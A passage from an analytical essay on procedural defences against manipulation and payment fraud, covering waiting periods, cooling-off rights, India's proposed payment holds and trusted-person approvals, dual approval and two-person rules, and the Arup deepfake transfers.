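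Admitting a mistake is also unpleasant, and people tend to discard information that suggests they made one. In the racetrack studies Sovern cites, people became more confident in a horse after choosing it. Politeness also keeps some buyers from acting. In the 1981 survey, 27% of dissatisfied buyers who had done nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson.

The cooling-off right may strengthen these pressures. Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, connects doorstep cooling-off rules with reciprocation (the wish to return a favour) and consistency. For example, a buyer might see the seller's explanation of the right to cancel as a favour and feel less able to cancel.

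Feeling committed to a decision weakens a right of withdrawal more than a waiting period, because the buyer has already signed and may have the goods. It can also weaken a waiting period, since someone who has told a friendly caller "yes, I'll do it on Thursday" has made a promise. A rule can limit this effect by letting the person drop the request without telling anyone or giving a reason.

### The sleeper effect

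Sometimes delay makes a message more persuasive. During the Second World War, researchers led by Carl Hovland found that an army propaganda film had more influence on American soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It can occur when a message comes with a discounting cue, a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source. People at first resist the message because of the cue, but later they remember the argument and no longer connect it with the cue.

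Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain" and ran a long series of experiments to find out when it occurs. It appeared mostly when the discounting cue came after the message. They proposed that the cue and the message act like competing messages, and that the cue's influence fades faster.

To use invented numbers, suppose an argument moves a person 10 points towards investing and a later warning moves them 8 points back, for a net shift of 2. If half of the argument's effect and a quarter of the warning's effect remain after some weeks, the net shift is 5 − 2 = 3. The person is then closer to investing than just after the warning, even though both effects have faded.

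The meta-analysis *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the results of many studies and found that people who had received a discounting cue became more persuaded over time when the arguments and the cue had both been strong at first. The increase was larger among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after the message.

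Those conditions resemble a common safeguard in which a person hears a detailed pitch and is then warned that it may be a scam. If the wait that follows is long, the person may remember the details but forget the warning. The research gives little reason to worry about this over a single night, since the soldiers' opinions took weeks to change. For waits of several weeks, it would be wise to repeat the warning just before the person can act.

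### Both designs against the five conditions

| Condition | Waiting period | Right of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, not content | Yes. A clock decides when the act is possible. | Yes. The buyer needs no reason. |
| Applies by default, with no waiver on the spot | Yes, if nobody can pay or plead to skip it. | No. The right is automatic, but the person has to use it. |
| Covers every path | Only the acts the rule names. A handgun law may leave out rifles. | No. It fails if the seller vanishes or the act is irreversible. |
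| Few, visible and reviewed escape hatches | Depends on who can grant exceptions for emergencies. | Mixed. The law lists its exceptions, but sellers may press buyers to waive the right. |
| Tolerable failure | Often, but some people can't afford to wait. | Usually. Most sellers in Sovern's survey said it cost them little or nothing. |

One contractor told the interviewers in Sovern's survey that he explained to customers how they could waive their right to cancel so that work could start immediately. A contractor may have an honest reason for this, such as fixing a roof before it rains, but a dishonest one can make the same offer.

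Delay can also make a rule unpopular. A 1974 US law required at least 12 days between certain disclosures and the completion of a home purchase. Angry buyers who wanted to move in mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game, chanting "down with RESPA", the law's initials. Congress later amended the law, and the disclosure period shrank to one business day. Many lawmakers prefer rights of withdrawal, perhaps because these inconvenience almost nobody, although they protect fewer people.

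A waiting period can be combined with other limits. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2025) asked members of the American public to set rules for someone playing a risky game with large prizes. Participants expected a day's delay to make the average player more cautious, but those who imposed one didn't relax their cap on how much risk a player could take. These findings don't establish whether the participants were right, but combining a delay with a cap is sensible. For example, a company could delay all payments to new accounts and also limit the size of those payments.

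### Which acts a wait can stop

A waiting period removes the kind of manipulation that works only while the target is panicking or until a false deadline passes, provided that the person can't skip the wait and must choose again at the end. A right of withdrawal doesn't remove this manipulation, but it lets some people repair the damage if they notice in time and the other party is still there to repay them.

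The attacker's best response to a waiting period is to use a story that still works after the delay. The caller can tell the clerk on Monday that the acquisition closes on Friday and that the payment request has to go in today. A one-day delay won't stop this attempt by itself, because it doesn't depend on haste. But the attempt takes more work, and it gives the clerk several days to mention the acquisition to a colleague. The extra work is a burden for human fraudsters, but AI systems can do much of it easily.

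A waiting period does little against a false belief that has settled. Much of the effect of an AI conversation can last longer than two weeks, even if the system never contacts the person again. Someone who has trusted an online investment adviser for months can request a transfer, wait calmly for the full 14 days, and then confirm it.

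## Payment holds and trusted-person checks against scams

Banks have to protect both customers who are rushed into a transfer by a caller and those who would calmly wait two weeks and still pay. Several countries now let or require banks to delay some payments, and India's central bank has proposed that a relative or friend approve some customers' large transfers. These rules are probably the largest current test of whether a procedure can stop manipulation that has already convinced its target, since they involve millions of ordinary people and real fraudsters.

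### Fraud in which the victim makes the payment

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal deceives people into sending money from their own accounts. "Push" means that the payer tells the bank to send the money, whereas in a pull payment, such as a direct debit, the recipient requests it. The fraud usually goes like this:

1. The criminal invents a reason to pay, perhaps while posing as a police officer, an investment adviser or a relative in trouble.
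2. The victim logs in, enters the recipient's details and approves the payment with a PIN or code.
3. The bank checks that the real customer is giving the order. This is true, so the bank sends the money.
4. Within seconds, the money reaches a mule account, which criminals have opened, bought or borrowed to receive it.
5. The criminals move it on through other accounts or withdraw it as cash.

*Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper the Reserve Bank of India published in April, reports that account takeovers have become negligible in India and that most payment fraud is now authorised. A stronger login doesn't help against authorised fraud, because the account holder is the one logging in.

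Instant settlement suits this fraud because it removes a delay that used to protect people by accident. A cheque took days to clear, so a victim who had doubts the next morning could still stop it. Card networks typically let customers dispute a payment to a shop afterwards, but the Reserve Bank points out that transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard.

India's national cybercrime portal recorded 2.8 million payment frauds in 2025, worth ₹22,931 crore (about ₹229 billion). The average loss was about ₹82,000.

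| Year | Reported frauds | Value (₹ billion) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | 5.5 | ₹21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | 22.9 | ₹33,000 |
| 2023 | 1,310,000 | 74.7 | ₹57,000 |
| 2024 | 2,400,000 | 228.5 | ₹95,000 |
| 2025 | 2,800,000 | 229.3 | ₹82,000 |

Some of the increase may come from victims reporting more often, but that alone would hardly explain why the average loss almost quadrupled.

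### India's proposed one-hour hold

The Reserve Bank's April paper proposed a one-hour hold on transfers above ₹10,000, roughly $100, from individuals and small businesses. The hold would work in four steps:

1. The customer orders a transfer, and the bank provisionally takes the money out of the account.
2. The bank keeps the money for an hour, during which the customer can cancel for any reason.
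3. If the payment looks unusual, the bank may explain its suspicion and ask the customer to confirm.
4. The money goes out at the end of the hour unless the customer has cancelled. A customer who has heard the bank's warning can still insist on paying.

Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt.

The Reserve Bank argues that fraudsters depend on urgency and constant pressure, and that a delay would break their psychological control. A delay might do so if the victim hangs up. But an ordinary-looking payment goes through if the customer does nothing, as under a right of withdrawal, and a victim who spends the hour on the phone with the fraudster will probably let it go through.

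The ₹10,000 threshold is well chosen because the hold would leave most small payments alone and still cover nearly all the money lost to reported fraud. Transactions above the threshold make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the value. If those shares held in 2025, the average loss was about ₹179,000 above the threshold and about ₹2,200 below it.

Fraudsters would adapt. Moneylife's consumer explainer *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) lists splitting a large payment into small ones as a recognised risk. Taking ₹179,000 in amounts just under ₹10,000 requires 18 payments. Each gives the victim a chance to hesitate, and together they form a pattern that software can detect, so the threshold would still be a nuisance to fraudsters. With a threshold of ₹25,000, eight payments would be enough.

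### A trusted person's approval

The Reserve Bank also proposed that customers aged 70 and over, and customers with disabilities, name a trusted person who would have to approve their transfers above ₹50,000. Other customers could choose to join. Payments above that amount account for nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud, but this figure covers victims of all ages. Moneylife notes that comprehensive fraud figures by age aren't public, so it is unclear how much of that money the rule would protect.

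This check protects victims even if they do nothing further, because the bank doesn't send the money until the trusted person approves. The trusted person also hasn't been talking to the fraudster, and the Reserve Bank considers them unlikely to be under the same pressure as the account holder. That advantage is greatest when a caller imitates a relative in trouble, since the trusted person may be that relative or can easily ring them.

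A fraudster can respond by deceiving the trusted person too, or by having the victim persuade them. It is hard to refuse your own mother when she says, "I've checked, it's fine, please just approve it." The fraudster could also get the victim to nominate an accomplice. The Reserve Bank asked in its consultation whether banks should independently verify a trusted person who isn't their customer, or rely mainly on the account holder's declaration. A declaration would offer little protection, because the fraudster has already deceived the account holder.

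Most precedents for involving a third person give that person less power. Under a 2024 package from the Swedish Bankers' Association, banks may advise a customer to have a trusted person approve a particular transaction. In Ireland, a bank that suspects abuse can contact someone the customer has named, but that person can't block anything.

### How a victim could get around each check

The payer could waive the one-hour hold by marking a transfer as urgent, or could whitelist a recipient so that later payments to that account would not be held. The Reserve Bank acknowledges, as a drawback of its own proposal, that fraudsters may persuade victims to use the waiver. According to Moneylife, fraudsters already convince victims to add a new recipient early, so that the eventual payment looks normal.

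Removing the trusted person would take much longer. The customer would have to wait 24 hours after asking to opt out, and the bank would have to explain the risks before the opt-out took effect. Replacing the trusted person would also take 24 hours. A caller therefore couldn't get the money the same day by persuading the victim to drop the safeguard, but might succeed by waiting until the next day.

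Both ways around the safeguards could be made safer with little added burden. If a newly whitelisted recipient had to wait 24 hours for exempt status, customers could still exempt their landlord or their children, but a new exemption could not take effect during a scam call. Banks could also notify the trusted person as soon as the customer asks to remove them. The April paper contains no such notification requirement, so the 24 hours after a removal request could pass without anyone else learning of it.

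| Condition | One-hour hold | Trusted person |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, not content | Yes. The amount and a clock decide. | Partly. The amount triggers the check, but then a person judges the payment. |
| Applies by default, with no waiver on the spot | No. The payer can skip it immediately. | Yes for the groups it covers, since opting out takes 24 hours. |
| Covers every path | No. It leaves out small payments, merchants and cheques. | No. It has the same gaps and a higher threshold. |
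| Few, visible and reviewed escape hatches | No. Every customer can create exemptions, and nobody has to review them. | Better. Banks can list every opt-out and must discuss the risks first. |
| Tolerable failure | Usually. Most transfers can wait an hour. | Less often. An approver who can't be reached holds up an urgent payment, and the customer loses some independence. |

The hold fails mainly because customers can waive it. Without the waiver, it would at least apply to everyone who sends a large transfer to another person, however persuasive the caller. The trusted-person check has a better exit rule, but it relies on the trusted person's judgement and on the fraudster not reaching them.

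### What India proposed in November

On 23 November 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft rules that no longer included the hold, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). The draft kept the trusted person, but only as a voluntary service open to all customers. The public could comment until 14 December, and most of the rules would start on 1 July 2027.

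Yadav explains in *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts* how the voluntary version would work. A customer nominates an adult, both agree, and the customer chooses the amount above which the check applies. The trusted person then sees the amount and recipient of each large transfer and has one hour to approve or reject it. If they don't answer, the payment lapses. Starting the service or changing it takes 24 hours.

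However, the check will not apply to the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant transfers by phone, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). A banker quoted in Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026) estimated that UPI carries nearly 90% of India's online transactions. UPI's share of the stolen money may be quite different, since very large transfers often use other systems. Still, a fraudster who learns that a victim has a trusted person can avoid the check by asking for the money by UPI.

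The draft would also let customers block new outgoing payments with a "stop switch" and set their own limits. The stop switch helps people who already suspect a fraud, but a convinced victim has no reason to use it. Limits are more promising because a customer can set them calmly, long before a fraudster calls, but they work only if the customer can't raise them during the call. Digital payments would be switched off by default on new accounts, and banks would limit transfers for the first 24 hours after a customer turned digital payments on.

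It isn't clear why the Reserve Bank dropped the hold. MK's *RBI draft* reports that the Reserve Bank said it was acting on public feedback, and Business Standard's article gives no more specific reason. The known responses from banks don't explain the decision either. The bankers who spoke to Rediff in April worried about the cost of rebuilding systems for instant payment and weakening UPI's main attraction, its speed. One said that UPI handles 800–850 million payments a day, so holding even a small fraction would mean storing a very large number. Yet they broadly accepted the idea, and Angel One's *Banks Support RBI Proposal for 1-Hour Digital Payment Delay* (2026), which relays news reports from May, also describes banks as largely supportive. Their main request was a threshold of ₹25,000.

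Granting that request would have given up little protection. Payments above ₹10,000 account for 98.5% of the losses and those above ₹50,000 for nearly 92%, so payments between those amounts account for only about 6.5%. Moving the threshold to ₹25,000 would have left some part of that 6.5% uncovered, plus whatever fraudsters gained from being able to split payments more easily.

Bansal (2026), a former chief executive of the Reserve Bank's own Innovation Hub, raised a stronger objection in *Don’t Build Speed Bumps on India’s Digital Expressway*. He argued that many victims spend days or weeks under a fraudster's influence, so another hour won't make them recognise the scam. In his view, the real problem is that banks let criminals open and use mule accounts. He wanted faster detection, a shared register of suspicious accounts, and financial penalties for banks whose weak identity checks allow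 mule accounts.

Bansal is probably right about long scams, but his argument doesn't show that a hold is useless against short ones. The Reserve Bank's figures don't separate the two, so we can't use them to calculate how much money a one-hour hold might save. His argument also doesn't favour voluntary controls over a hold, because a person in the third week of a scam is even less likely to nominate a trusted person than to cancel a payment.

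The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) welcomed the draft but argued that customer controls alone can't address all these weaknesses. It also reported that India's Supreme Court, while hearing a fraud case, had pushed for banks to suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behaviour. That would bring India closer to the British approach, in which the bank decides when to delay a payment.

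### Holds in Britain, Singapore and Russia

The Reserve Bank's paper summarises the British and Singaporean rules. The Russian details come from a lawyer, Alexander Khaminsky. RIA Novosti's *Назван новый срок, на который банки смогут задерживать переводы* (2026) quotes him on a law that the lower house of parliament passed in June.

| Country | What triggers the hold | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty led to the payment order | Up to 72 hours |
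| Singapore | A high-risk step, such as using a new device or making a first transfer to a new recipient | At least 12 hours |
| Russia, from March 2027 | The customer has reconfirmed a payment that the bank considers suspicious | Up to 6 hours |

A British bank has to tell the customer about the hold and explain it. While the money stays in the customer's account, the bank can contact the recipient's bank or the police, who may know things about the recipient that the customer doesn't. This is a better use of a delay than leaving the customer alone to think, especially if the fraudster is still calling.

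Russia's rule is aimed at scam victims who confirm a payment twice. A bank will be able to wait up to six more hours and contact the customer again, whereas India's April proposal would have required a bank that had warned a customer to make the payment if the customer still wanted it. The new hold adds to Russia's existing 48-hour blocks on transfers to fraudulent accounts. Khaminsky warns that banks may use the power rather arbitrarily and inconvenience people who know what they are doing.

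Both the British and the Russian holds depend on suspicion, so they don't meet the condition that a safeguard work by mechanism. A fraudster can coach the victim to make a payment look ordinary, such as by sending a few small amounts to the same account first. Suspicion also produces false alarms, even with good software, because fraud is rare among payments. In an invented example, a bank screens 1 million transfers, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software catches 90 of these but also flags 1% of the honest transfers, or about 10,000. Staff must question about 111 honest customers for every victim they reach, and the victim may sound as certain as the others.

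Singapore's 12-hour period starts when a customer takes a defined high-risk step, so nobody has to recognise a scam. During that period, the bank may suspend or limit payments from the account. This can stop a caller who has just persuaded someone to pay a new recipient and needs the money immediately. It also delays everyone who has bought a new phone or is paying a new plumber, so the definition of a high-risk step is important. A fraudster who can wait can avoid the delay by getting the victim to take that step a day before the payment.

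### What the results would need to show

The one-hour hold never came into force, and India's trusted-person service and Russia's six-hour hold haven't started, so none of the three has any results. The Reserve Bank cites Britain and Singapore as precedents but doesn't report how much money their rules have saved, how many victims confirmed the payment anyway or how many legitimate payments the rules delayed.

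The share of victims who confirm the payment matters most. One banker told Rediff that even a 20–30% reduction in fraud would make the Indian hold worthwhile, or ₹46–69 billion a year at 2025 levels. Since the hold would cover 98.5% of the losses, customers would have to cancel payments worth about 20% of the covered losses to reduce fraud by 20%. If fraudsters talked victims into waiving the hold for half of the covered losses, customers would have to cancel about 41% of the rest. These estimates assume that fraudsters don't split payments or get around the rule in other ways.

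We have little reason to be confident that so many would cancel. In the negotiation experiment described earlier, most people who had a chance to reconsider after a day gave the same answer, even though no fraudster was coaching them. A bank's warning does add information that those people lacked, so it could have a larger effect. A bank could measure this by randomly assigning customers to different hold lengths and warnings, then counting cancellations and later fraud reports.

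Comparing total losses before and after a rule would be much less informative. Reported losses in India tripled between 2023 and 2024, then rose by only 0.4% in 2025, before the Reserve Bank had proposed the hold. If a hold had begun in January 2025, this comparison would have made it look very effective.

### When the victim is willing to wait

Some of the most expensive scams are slow. In a "digital arrest", criminals pose as police or other officials, accuse the victim of a crime and keep them under watch by video call, sometimes for days. Fear can therefore last much longer than an hour if the persuader keeps renewing it. Victims filed more than 21,900 complaints and reported ₹647 crore in losses from January to August 2026, according to Business Standard's editorial. That is about ₹295,000 per complaint, 3.6 times the average for all reported payment frauds in 2025.

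False romances and fake investments rely more on trust. Suppose an AI system posing as a friendly man messages a retired teacher online every day for a month, then recommends a trading app. She sends ₹5,000, and the app shows a fake profit. Over the next two months, she sends larger and larger amounts.

The one-hour hold doesn't bother her because she isn't in a hurry, and by the second payment she has whitelisted the recipient. A 12-hour or 72-hour delay won't change her mind by itself. If she has to opt out of a safeguard 24 hours in advance, she can opt out on Sunday and pay on Monday.

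A trusted person has a better chance. If her daughter sees a request to approve ₹200,000 for a stranger, she will probably ask about it, and she has no relationship with the man to protect. But if the threshold is ₹50,000, the teacher can send ₹49,000 twenty times, or ₹980,000 in all, without her daughter seeing a request. A limit on each payment is therefore a poor defence against a scam that lasts months. A better rule would add up everything a customer sends to new recipients over, say, three months, and require approval once the total passes the threshold. It would count all new recipients together because the fraudster can keep supplying new mule accounts.

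Delay can also help a victim who never doubts the scam. Suppose the bank holds her transfer for 72 hours, and on the second day another victim reports the same account. If the banks share a register of suspicious accounts, as Bansal proposed, her bank can then stop the payment. The longer the hold, the more likely such a report is to arrive in time. Sharing reports works badly if every victim pays into a new account, and in a slow scam the other victims may not have noticed the fraud yet.

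A check on the recipient applies even when the victim has no doubts. The Reserve Bank's April paper proposed that an account without additional checks could receive at most ₹25 lakh (₹2.5 million) a year. The bank would show any further money in the account but not release it until the recipient proved that the payment was genuine. If the recipient didn't do so within 30 days, the bank would return the money to the sender. The teacher couldn't waive this rule, although she might sign a false invoice to help her friend get the money released.

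But the ceiling was high. An otherwise unused account could receive the money from about 30 average-sized frauds before reaching it, and about 92,000 such accounts could have received all the money reported stolen in 2025. Banks could have set lower limits, which would have forced criminals to find more accounts. The Reserve Bank left this proposal out of the November draft too.

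## Separation of duties, dual approval and the two-person rule

A trusted relative can stop a bank transfer even when the customer has no doubts about it, because the relative hasn't spent months talking to the fraudster. Companies and armed forces have long applied the same idea to their own staff. Separation of duties divides a task so that no single person can carry out all its steps. Dual approval requires two people to authorise the same act. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present and act together.

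| Rule | Paying a new supplier | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One employee registers the supplier's bank account, another enters the invoice and a third releases the money. | A missile crew can't launch without a code that somebody else transmits. |
| Dual approval | Two managers each approve the payment, perhaps hours apart and in different cities. | A second control centre, or a command aircraft, must agree to the crew's launch. |
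| Two-person rule | Two employees sit at one terminal and watch each other make the payment. | At least two authorised people are present whenever anyone works on a weapon. |

The three rules protect differently against a persuasive caller. Under dual approval, managers in different cities may never hear the same call. Under the two-person rule, two people at one terminal are well placed to catch each other stealing or making mistakes, but a caller on speakerphone reaches both at once. Under separation of duties, the employee who releases the money may check only whether the invoice matches the order, not whether the supplier exists.

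### Where the rules come from

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is to use locks that need two keys. Different people or organisations can then hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to the computer scientist Roger Needham and note that banks already used it for safe-deposit boxes.

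Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that a user who isn't on a file's list of permitted readers may still be able to gain access by changing the list, or by changing who can change it. Likewise, if a finance clerk can choose or replace the second approver, a fraudster who has convinced the clerk may control both approvals.

David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computer science in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, whereas companies cared more about preventing fraud and error. They divided a purchase into ordering the goods, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who can do all four can order from an invented company and pay it, and the books will still balance. If different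 people do these steps, the fraud requires a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson also suggested assigning people to the steps at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

Manipulation gets around this defence because it doesn't require the employees to conspire. The second employee can be honest and still believe the same false story as the first.

American nuclear weapons have the strictest of these rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people during any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must understand the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways to defeat a weapon's protections, from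 joining a two-person team that could give them access to a weapon.

The launch procedure for Minuteman missiles combined all three rules. Crews needed a code from outside, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains. Two officers then had to turn their keys simultaneously. The locks were 12 feet apart, so nobody could turn both, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The two key turns produced only one launch "vote", and the National Park Service, which runs a former launch site, says that a second had to come from another control centre or an airborne one.

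These rules protect against a rogue or confused officer, but the president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. If somebody deceived a president into giving that order, the crews would receive a genuine code. The keys and votes confirm that an order is authentic, but nobody in the launch centre is responsible for checking whether the reasons behind it are true.

### The arithmetic of a second approver

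If a fraudulent request fools each of two approvers with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, it fools both with probability *p*². With *p* = 0.2, a second approver reduces the fraudster's chance of success from 20% to 4%.

People who work together rarely make independent errors. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how closely their errors go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the approvers are always right or wrong together. To include it, score each approver 1 if the request fools them and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that the request fools both, minus *p*². Since ρ is the covariance divided by the variance,

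P(both fooled) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

| With *p* = 0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request fools both approvers | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| It fools the second, if it has already fooled the first | 20% | 60% | 100% |

If the two approvers' errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the second approver adds only delay. At ρ = 0.5, two approvers are still better than one, but the fraudster succeeds three times as often as against independent approvers.

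More approvers don't necessarily solve the problem. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if approvers reacted identically to half of all fraudulent requests and independently to the other half. Two approvers would then fail 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of the time, as in the table. Three would fail 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4% of the time, and the failure rate would stay above 10% however many approvers were added. If all errors were independent, a third approver would cut the failure rate from 4% to 0.8%.

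If a more persuasive AI system doubles *p* from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of fooling two independent approvers quadruples, from 4% to 16%. AI also makes repeated attempts easier. A fraudster with a 4% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody learns from earlier ones. A company can make sure people do learn by reporting each refused request to everyone who approves payments.

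### Why two people fail together

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner that had several hydraulic lines so that the pilots could still steer if one broke. All the lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut them all.

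The simplest common cause of failure among approvers is a shared message. If the clerk forwards the director's email to the second approver, or invites them to the video call, one forgery could convince both. Shared software can have the same effect. If two employees separately ask the same AI assistant whether an invoice looks genuine and it misses the forgery, both will get the wrong answer, however carefully the company has separated their jobs.

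Colleagues also tend to have similar training and expectations. If everyone in a finance department believes that acquisitions are always secret and rushed, a secret and rushed request will seem normal to all of them. A request that appears to come from the finance director is also harder to refuse, because both approvers would rather not annoy the director.

The most troublesome cause may be that the first approver persuades the second. A clerk who has been taken in by the caller will summarise the request, probably leave out whatever seemed odd, and add "I've just spoken to her, it's fine." The clerk has no reason to lie and shows no sign of it, so may well be more convincing than the fraudster.

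The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires two independent safeguards against every credible sequence of events that could lead to an accidental nuclear detonation. The first must interrupt the sequence, and the second must work if the first has failed. Safeguards that need each other to work count as one. Preferably, the first comes as early in the sequence as practical and the second as late as possible. A company could copy this by having one employee verify a new bank account when somebody registers it and another verify the payment just before the money leaves. A fraudster would then have to get past two checks, made at different times and on different facts.

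### Laboratory evidence on shared responsibility

Auditors call dual approval the four-eyes principle. Experiments have mostly tested it against corruption, where the participants know they are breaking the rules, and the results are discouraging.

In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people roll dice in private. The first player reported a number, and the second saw that report before rolling and reporting their own. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that number of euros. Otherwise they got nothing. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time. The pairs reported matches about 82% of the time, compared with about 55% for people who made both rolls alone. Players lied less when their earnings no longer depended on the same outcome.

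Schickora tested the principle more directly with a bribery game in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011). Requiring two officials to decide together made corrupt choices more common than leaving the decision to one. The officials' messages to each other suggest this happened because arguments about their own profit crowded out concern for the people the corruption would hurt.

Deceived approvers don't expect to profit from a fraud, so these results can't show how often two honest people would believe the same lie. They do suggest that a company shouldn't give both approvers a bonus for closing a deal on time, because both would then have a reason to overlook the same warning signs.

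*Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), an experiment on inspection, is closer to the problem of an inattentive second approver. Cymek and colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half knew that a robot had already checked each board. Late in the experiment, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of them on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3, although they spent about as long looking. The study was small, but its setting resembles a finance department where software screens each payment and an employee then confirms it.

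### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

One way redundancy can backfire is common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells an aircraft example in which extra engines protect against an engine stopping, but each one also adds a chance of a fire that destroys the whole plane. Similarly, an extra guard may be working for the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

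Guards may also shirk, because each relies on the others to be watching. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem. Finally, people who feel protected may take bigger risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. For example, a clerk might enter a doubtful payment because he expects a manager to check it.

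Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards, each is useless. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn (2004) showed that the model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. He considered it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a factor such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard does the job.

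| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in every version, even Sagan's, and the versions differ on the third and later guards. That is encouraging for dual approval, although the table ignores common-cause failures. A second approver can help even if each approver is less careful because the other is there. If one careful approver misses 20% of fraudulent requests, two independent approvers together miss fewer as long as each misses less than about 45%, since 0.45² is about 0.2.

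Bunn also argued that extra staff can reduce the danger from insiders. A site with very few guards may not have enough people to assign two to every critical task. If three attackers face five guards, one traitor among the guards could decide the fight, but one among twenty probably couldn't.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site whose managers hire more guards whenever security falls. The simulation supported two of Sagan's three reasons. Infiltration made the policy backfire because the managers' capacity to supervise guards didn't grow with the number of guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the policy backfire by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltrators. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody in this debate had measured how much real guards shirk. Sagan later said in CISAC's *Insider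 Threats* (2017) that his exchange with Bunn was rather theoretical and had made them realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

### The Arup transfers

The fraud against the engineering consultancy Arup in early 2024 shows how one deception can imitate several independent witnesses. According to Hong Kong police, an employee in the company's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from its chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the financial officer and several other colleagues, and recognised their faces and voices. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

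The employee's suspicion worked as a safeguard until the call overcame it with what looked like confirmation from a group of people. All of them came from the same source, so ρ in the formula was 1.

Arup later said the attackers had not compromised its internal systems, so a stronger login would have made no difference. Public accounts don't cover the company's approval rules, including whether anyone else had to release the payments.

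Dual approval might have failed here. A second approver who joined the call would have seen the same familiar faces, and one who asked the employee would have heard a sincere account of a meeting with the financial officer. The demand for secrecy also gave the employee a reason not to consult anyone else.

The payments would have stopped if the bank or the payment system had refused to release them until a second employee had called the financial officer on a number from the company's own records. A limit on total payments to new accounts would have reduced the loss even if everyone had believed the story. The 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, so if they all fell within a week, a limit of $2 million a week would have held back more than 90% of the money.

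### Calling back on a number already on file

Call-back verification means ending the incoming contact and starting a new one through details the company already has. For a payment request, it could work like this:

1. The clerk enters the payment, and the payment system holds it.
2. A second employee looks up the requester's phone number in the company directory, ignoring any number in the message.
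3. The second employee rings and asks an open question, such as "What payments have you asked for today?"
4. The requester names the amount and the recipient.
5. The second employee releases the payment if the details match, and reports the request as a suspected fraud if they don't.

A person who calls back to check a request doesn't have to recognise a forged face or voice. An AI system can imitate the finance director perfectly on an incoming call and still be unable to answer the director's real phone. Asking an open-ended question matters because a busy director might say yes to "You did approve that transfer, didn't you?" without thinking about which transfer it was.

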